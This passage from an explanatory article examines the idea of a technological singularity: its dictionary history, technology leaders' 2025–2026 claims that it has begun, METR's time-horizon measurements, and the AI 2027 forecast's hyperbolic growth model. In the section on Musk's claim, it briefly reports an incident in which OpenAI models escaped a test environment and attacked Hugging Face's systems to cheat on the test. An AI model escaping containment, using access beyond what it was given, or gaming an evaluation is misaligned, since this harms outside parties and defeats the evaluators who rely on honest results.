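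A hard take-off also doesn't have to involve an intelligence explosion. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky came to think that ordinary improvements by human engineers might produce a big enough leap in ability before AI began to improve itself.

### In the dictionary

Dictionaries of science fiction took up the new sense early. Jeff Prucher (2010), who edited one of them, *Brave New Words*, told the American Dialect Society's mailing list that he knew of only one other dictionary with Vinge's sense, the online Wiktionary, though he hadn't checked them all. The *Oxford English Dictionary* didn't have it at the time. Prucher was answering Robin Hamilton, who wondered whether the growth of Google and Wikipedia might count as "mini-singularity events", and whether the word added anything to "tipping point" or "change of state".

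The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, which grew out of a project of the *Oxford English Dictionary*, now defines the singularity as the point at which technological innovation "radically transforms society", especially the point at which artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence. It gives "the transition to posthumanity" as another meaning. The definition doesn't require infinite or even accelerating growth. It also leaves out unpredictability, although that is prominent in the dictionary's first quotation, from Vinge.

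Its latest quotation, from *The New Yorker* in 2011, shows how far the meaning had drifted. The magazine presents the Singularity as Kurzweil's name for the moment when AI becomes at least as strong as humankind, and IBM's Watson, a computer that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as a step towards it. Kurzweil, however, expected machines to match human brains well before the Singularity.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often people have used the word in this sense, so we can't say how quickly it spread or whether its use fell after the Institute changed its name. A simple count of "singularity" in books or newspapers would include its uses in mathematics and in writing about black holes. The *Historical Dictionary*'s seven quotations don't show how common the word was either, because contributors to such a dictionary look for early or revealing examples, not a representative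 sample.

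## Claims that the singularity has begun

Since 2025, several leaders of technology companies have said that the singularity is under way or about to start. Kahn (2026) collected most of these statements for *Fortune* in *Welcome to the singularity*.

| Date | Speaker | Words | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | AI has begun to help build better AI |
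| January 2026 | Elon Musk | "we have entered the singularity" | Not explained |
| July 2026 | Altman | "We're now, like, in the singularity" | Something he once joked about has arrived |
| August 2026 | Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe | "the world had entered the singularity" | AI is changing business, as of 1 January |
| October 2026 | Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | "The singularity is here" | Science is becoming too fast for people to follow |
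| By November 2026 | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | "in the foothills of the singularity" | The main change is still ahead |
| December 2026 | Altman | "on the eve of the singularity" | Models far smarter than people are close |

### Sam Altman's three statements

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman wrote that the takeoff had started, meaning that people had begun to use AI to build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" because AI was not yet rewriting its own code without human help.

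The event horizon is a good metaphor for what Altman describes, because an astronaut notices nothing special when she crosses one, and Altman found life so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit", with each wonder soon becoming routine. He had exponential progress in mind, which he wrote "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve", and an exponential curve has no singularity.

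Altman's essay prompted heated arguments on social media, according to Fortune (2025). In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objected to "gentle" more than to "singularity". In his view, Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it clearly would not be.

Altman went further in July 2026, saying on the podcast *Relentless* that he and his colleagues were now in the moment they used to talk about at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way". Journalists defined the singularity differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes it as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, describes it as AI that surpasses humans.

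Less than five months later, Altman put the singularity in the future again. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Altman struggled to form a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. He wanted limits on AI so that people could still "make good predictions about the future", which is close to Vinge's concern. He was also not very confident that fully automated self-improvement would go well for people.

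Altman's claims to be in the singularity in July and on its eve in December can't both be true if the word means the same thing each time. Perhaps in July he meant AI that helps to improve AI, and in December what will happen once AI improves AI without people. The black hole analogy explains only some of his statements. Anything that falls into a black hole crosses the event horizon before it reaches the singularity, so Altman could have been past the event horizon in 2025 and on the eve of the singularity in December 2026, but this would still contradict his July claim.

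### What the others meant

Musk repeated his claim in July, in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. The post mentioned an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the test. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident didn't amount to a singularity. Losing control of an AI would be part of one, he said, but the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models had been pursuing a task people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

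Jackson's test is about autonomy, so an AI could fail it while improving very fast. Quiroz-Gutierrez raised a different problem with Altman's version. If the singularity begins while people are still in charge and daily life looks normal, anyone can take each new AI ability as another sign that it has arrived, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against the claim.

The Collisons admitted in their letter to Stripe's investors that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". According to figures Stripe gave Kahn, new sign-ups rose by 50% in a year, the largest jump in the company's history. The number of firms that incorporated through Stripe more than doubled, and the median new customer of 2026 was earning 50% more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. These changes are large, but each compares one year with the year before, and learning anything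 about the shape of the curve would require at least another year of data. Kahn also cites an analysis in which one-person firms had increased by 20% since 2025 while larger new firms had hardly increased. Some of the boom may therefore consist of people working alone with AI who would once have joined or hired others.

Clark gave the fullest explanation, in a lecture to economists, bankers and officials at the International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had begun. He quoted Vinge's 1993 essay, but his own definition depends only on pace, not on the superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered essential.

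Clark's evidence was that AI had started to do frontier research. He mentioned solutions to famous mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, viruses that biologists had designed with AI, and AI systems that run laboratory equipment. These examples show what AI can do, but they don't measure how fast science is moving. On that point, Clark mostly forecast that all of science would speed up "in the coming years". He noted that for half a century, research had become less productive per researcher while the number of researchers grew, and argued that AI could change this.

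None of the speakers based the claim on a growth equation or on statistical tests like those Nordhaus ran on the American economy. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Clark all lead companies that develop AI, so they aren't disinterested. Clark acknowledged this, saying that he both narrates events in AI and helps bring them about. The lack of an equation doesn't make them wrong, because none of them predicted anything infinite, but the shape of the growth has to be determined from other people's data.

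### What METR measured

Much of the data comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people take to do them. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take these people an hour. Bloom and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

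Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. At that pace, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. On a new set of harder tasks, the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter. If that error is the same for every task, it doesn't change the doubling time.

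The meaning of a doubling in time horizon is less clear. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an AI improved steadily, its time horizon would grow quickly through the first range and then more slowly, so the chart would show a burst of growth caused by the scale.

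The tasks also differ from most work because METR can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse when METR tested their judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use in their own offices. The measure was the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models of September 2026, extrapolating from METR's chart gave 26.7 hours, but OpenAI's figures gave about 12 minutes. A gap that stayed the same size wouldn't affect the shape of the curve, but Naam found that this one was widening, because the task length in OpenAI's figures grew much more slowly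 between June and October than the chart implied. However, four months is a short period, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the office tasks may have been impossible.

METR also analysed pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. OpenAI had published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

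A fit with two straight lines allows only one change of pace, so it can't show whether progress kept accelerating after February. Loss is also an awkward measure for detecting a singularity, because it can't fall below zero, which would be perfect prediction, and its relation to ability is unknown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training. According to Mowshowitz, Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, partly because OpenAI had used only a small sample of text.

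Other measures did not speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR note of 5 December, explains that the loss data break with their earlier trend while two broad indices of AI capability do not. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) also presents a loss curve for Anthropic's models, and notes that loss does not measure anything models learn in the later stages of training.

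The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research concerns Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, though anything from 1.3 to three times as fast would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

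### One change of pace or many

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time falls linearly and reaches zero on a definite date. A switch from one exponential to a faster one, like the jumps Hanson describes in the world economy, is not hyperbolic because the doubling time settles at a new value after the switch.

Two estimates of the doubling time are not enough to distinguish hyperbolic growth from a single switch to a faster exponential. If the doubling time for AI were seven months in mid-2022 and 3.6 months in mid-2026, a straight line through those points would reach zero in autumn 2030. That date would be weak evidence of a singularity, because a straight line passes through any two points and the same numbers also fit a single switch. Distinguishing the two requires later estimates that show whether the doubling time keeps falling after the switch.

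Epoch AI fitted several shapes to data on AI capabilities, including a straight line, a line with one bend, and smoothly accelerating curves. It found acceleration in three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. It found no acceleration in a fourth measure, but this had only about a year of early data, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

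The cause of a speed-up also matters, because some causes can operate only once. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd listed several possible reasons for a jump in the abilities of Anthropic's models in 2026. Anthropic might have been catching up with competitors, or might have trained an unusually large model, which brings forward progress that would have come later. Neither would lead to lasting acceleration. But the acceleration could continue if models were learning general skills that help with tasks of any length, or were making researchers much more productive. Todd didn't think researcher productivity explained the jump.

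The break in OpenAI's loss curve also has an ordinary explanation, which is that delayed progress arrived together. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw didn't claim to know that this explanation was true, but thought it should be the default unless someone offered a better one.

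The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar argument about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. On Epoch's index of AI capabilities, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began to train models to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's progress was roughly linear before and after its single acceleration. If AI assistance had caused Anthropic's acceleration and was building on itself, one might expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast as before. Anthropic may simply have adopted the same training methods later.

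That straight line appears on Epoch's index, but METR's time horizon for mostly the same models grows exponentially, so Walsh's warning about scales applies to real data too.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic but treats whether this will cause further speed-ups as a separate question. For that to happen, more capable AI has to do more research, more research labour has to produce more results even when the supply of chips stays fixed, and those results have to make AI more capable again. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He also rules out the strictest views about chip shortages, because labour has already doubled the pace without running into one, though one might still come later. He concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but "still could go either way". Even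 without acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, which he thinks is more than people can handle.

### The AI 2027 forecast

One prominent forecast of this period did contain a literal singularity. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described how AI might take over the work of programmers and then become superintelligent within the year 2027. To estimate when AI would outdo the best human programmers, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built a separate model that extended METR's time horizons. In some of its simulations the horizon grew exponentially. In others, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a time T, all of them together take

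T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T/(1 − 0.9) = 10T

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time. This is hyperbolic growth in the wider sense, with ε at about 0.15 in the general growth equation. If the first doubling started in March 2025 and took 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite 45 months later, in December 2028. If the first doubling took seven months, the date would be January 2031.

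In June 2025, the blogger titotal criticized the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the main objections was that little justification had been given for this curve, although it largely determined the result.

The problem with shrinking doublings is that the date they predict hardly depends on how good AI is today, which is what METR measures. Suppose that AI starts with a horizon of one hour and needs one of 128 hours, which is seven doublings away. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an exponential takes 31.5 months to get there, and the shrinking doublings take 23.5. If AI instead starts about a thousand times worse, with a horizon of 3.5 seconds, the exponential takes 45 months longer, but the shrinking doublings take only 14 months longer. With shrinking doublings, AI reaches any horizon within 45 months, however bad it is at the start.

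Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms in his reply but defended growth faster than exponential. The time horizon is the task length at which an AI's success rate drops to half. He argued that if AI ever becomes better than people at tasks of every length, there is no such length, so its horizon is infinite, which exponential growth never reaches.

The argument works, but it doesn't support the 10%, or any other smooth approach to infinity. The horizon might grow exponentially for years and then jump when developers solve whatever still prevents AI from working on very long tasks. The argument also means that the singularity in this forecast is mild, because the horizon can become infinite without the AI becoming infinitely capable, as in Ord's example of the perfectly reliable machine.

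The forecasters have since changed their method. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. In the variant where doublings get shorter, each month taken off the first doubling moves the date when the time horizon becomes infinite ten months earlier, so even this small revision would make a large difference. By August they were looking for a better measure than time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that people strongly disagree about how far the trend will exceed an exponential, which can lead to "vastly different predictions". They also weren't sure that any finite horizon would be enough for AI to replace programmers.

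They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. When that gain doubles, they work twice as fast as they would without AI, and when it doubles again, three times as fast. They estimate how long the gain takes to double and extend the trend until AI could do the programming alone. Like Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates, the resulting date is when an exponential crosses a threshold.

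Forecasters have dropped the singularity from their equations, but they don't predict slower progress as a result. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and his colleagues all expected AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They used the term "intelligence explosion" in their headline.

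METR's future measurements could test the variant in which doubling times shrink. Under the 10% rule, the doubling time falls by a tenth of a month every month. If it was 3.6 months in November 2026, it should be 2.4 months a year later, 1.2 months the year after that, and zero in November 2029. The table compares this with an ordinary exponential and with growth that keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity.

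| Successive doubling times from November 2026, in months | Growth after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6, 3.6, 3.6, 3.6 … | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 3.6, 3.24, 2.95, 2.7 … (32.4/(n + 8) for the nth doubling) | 14-fold | about 650-fold | about 170,000-fold |
| 3.6, 3.24, 2.92, 2.62 … (each 10% shorter) | 14-fold | about 1,400-fold | infinite |

The 10% rule requires the doubling time to fall by a third by November 2027, while ErnestScribbler's variations in the analysis changed it by less than a tenth, so a doubling time still near 3.6 months by then would be strong evidence against the rule. A doubling time near 2.4 months would show that growth was accelerating, but not that it was heading for infinity, because the curve in the middle row would also have reached about 2.5 months. The two accelerating curves separate clearly only in the second and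 third years. Under the 10% rule, a horizon of 27 hours would have grown to about 37,000 hours by November 2028, nearly 19 years of full-time work, and METR cannot wait for people to finish tasks that long.
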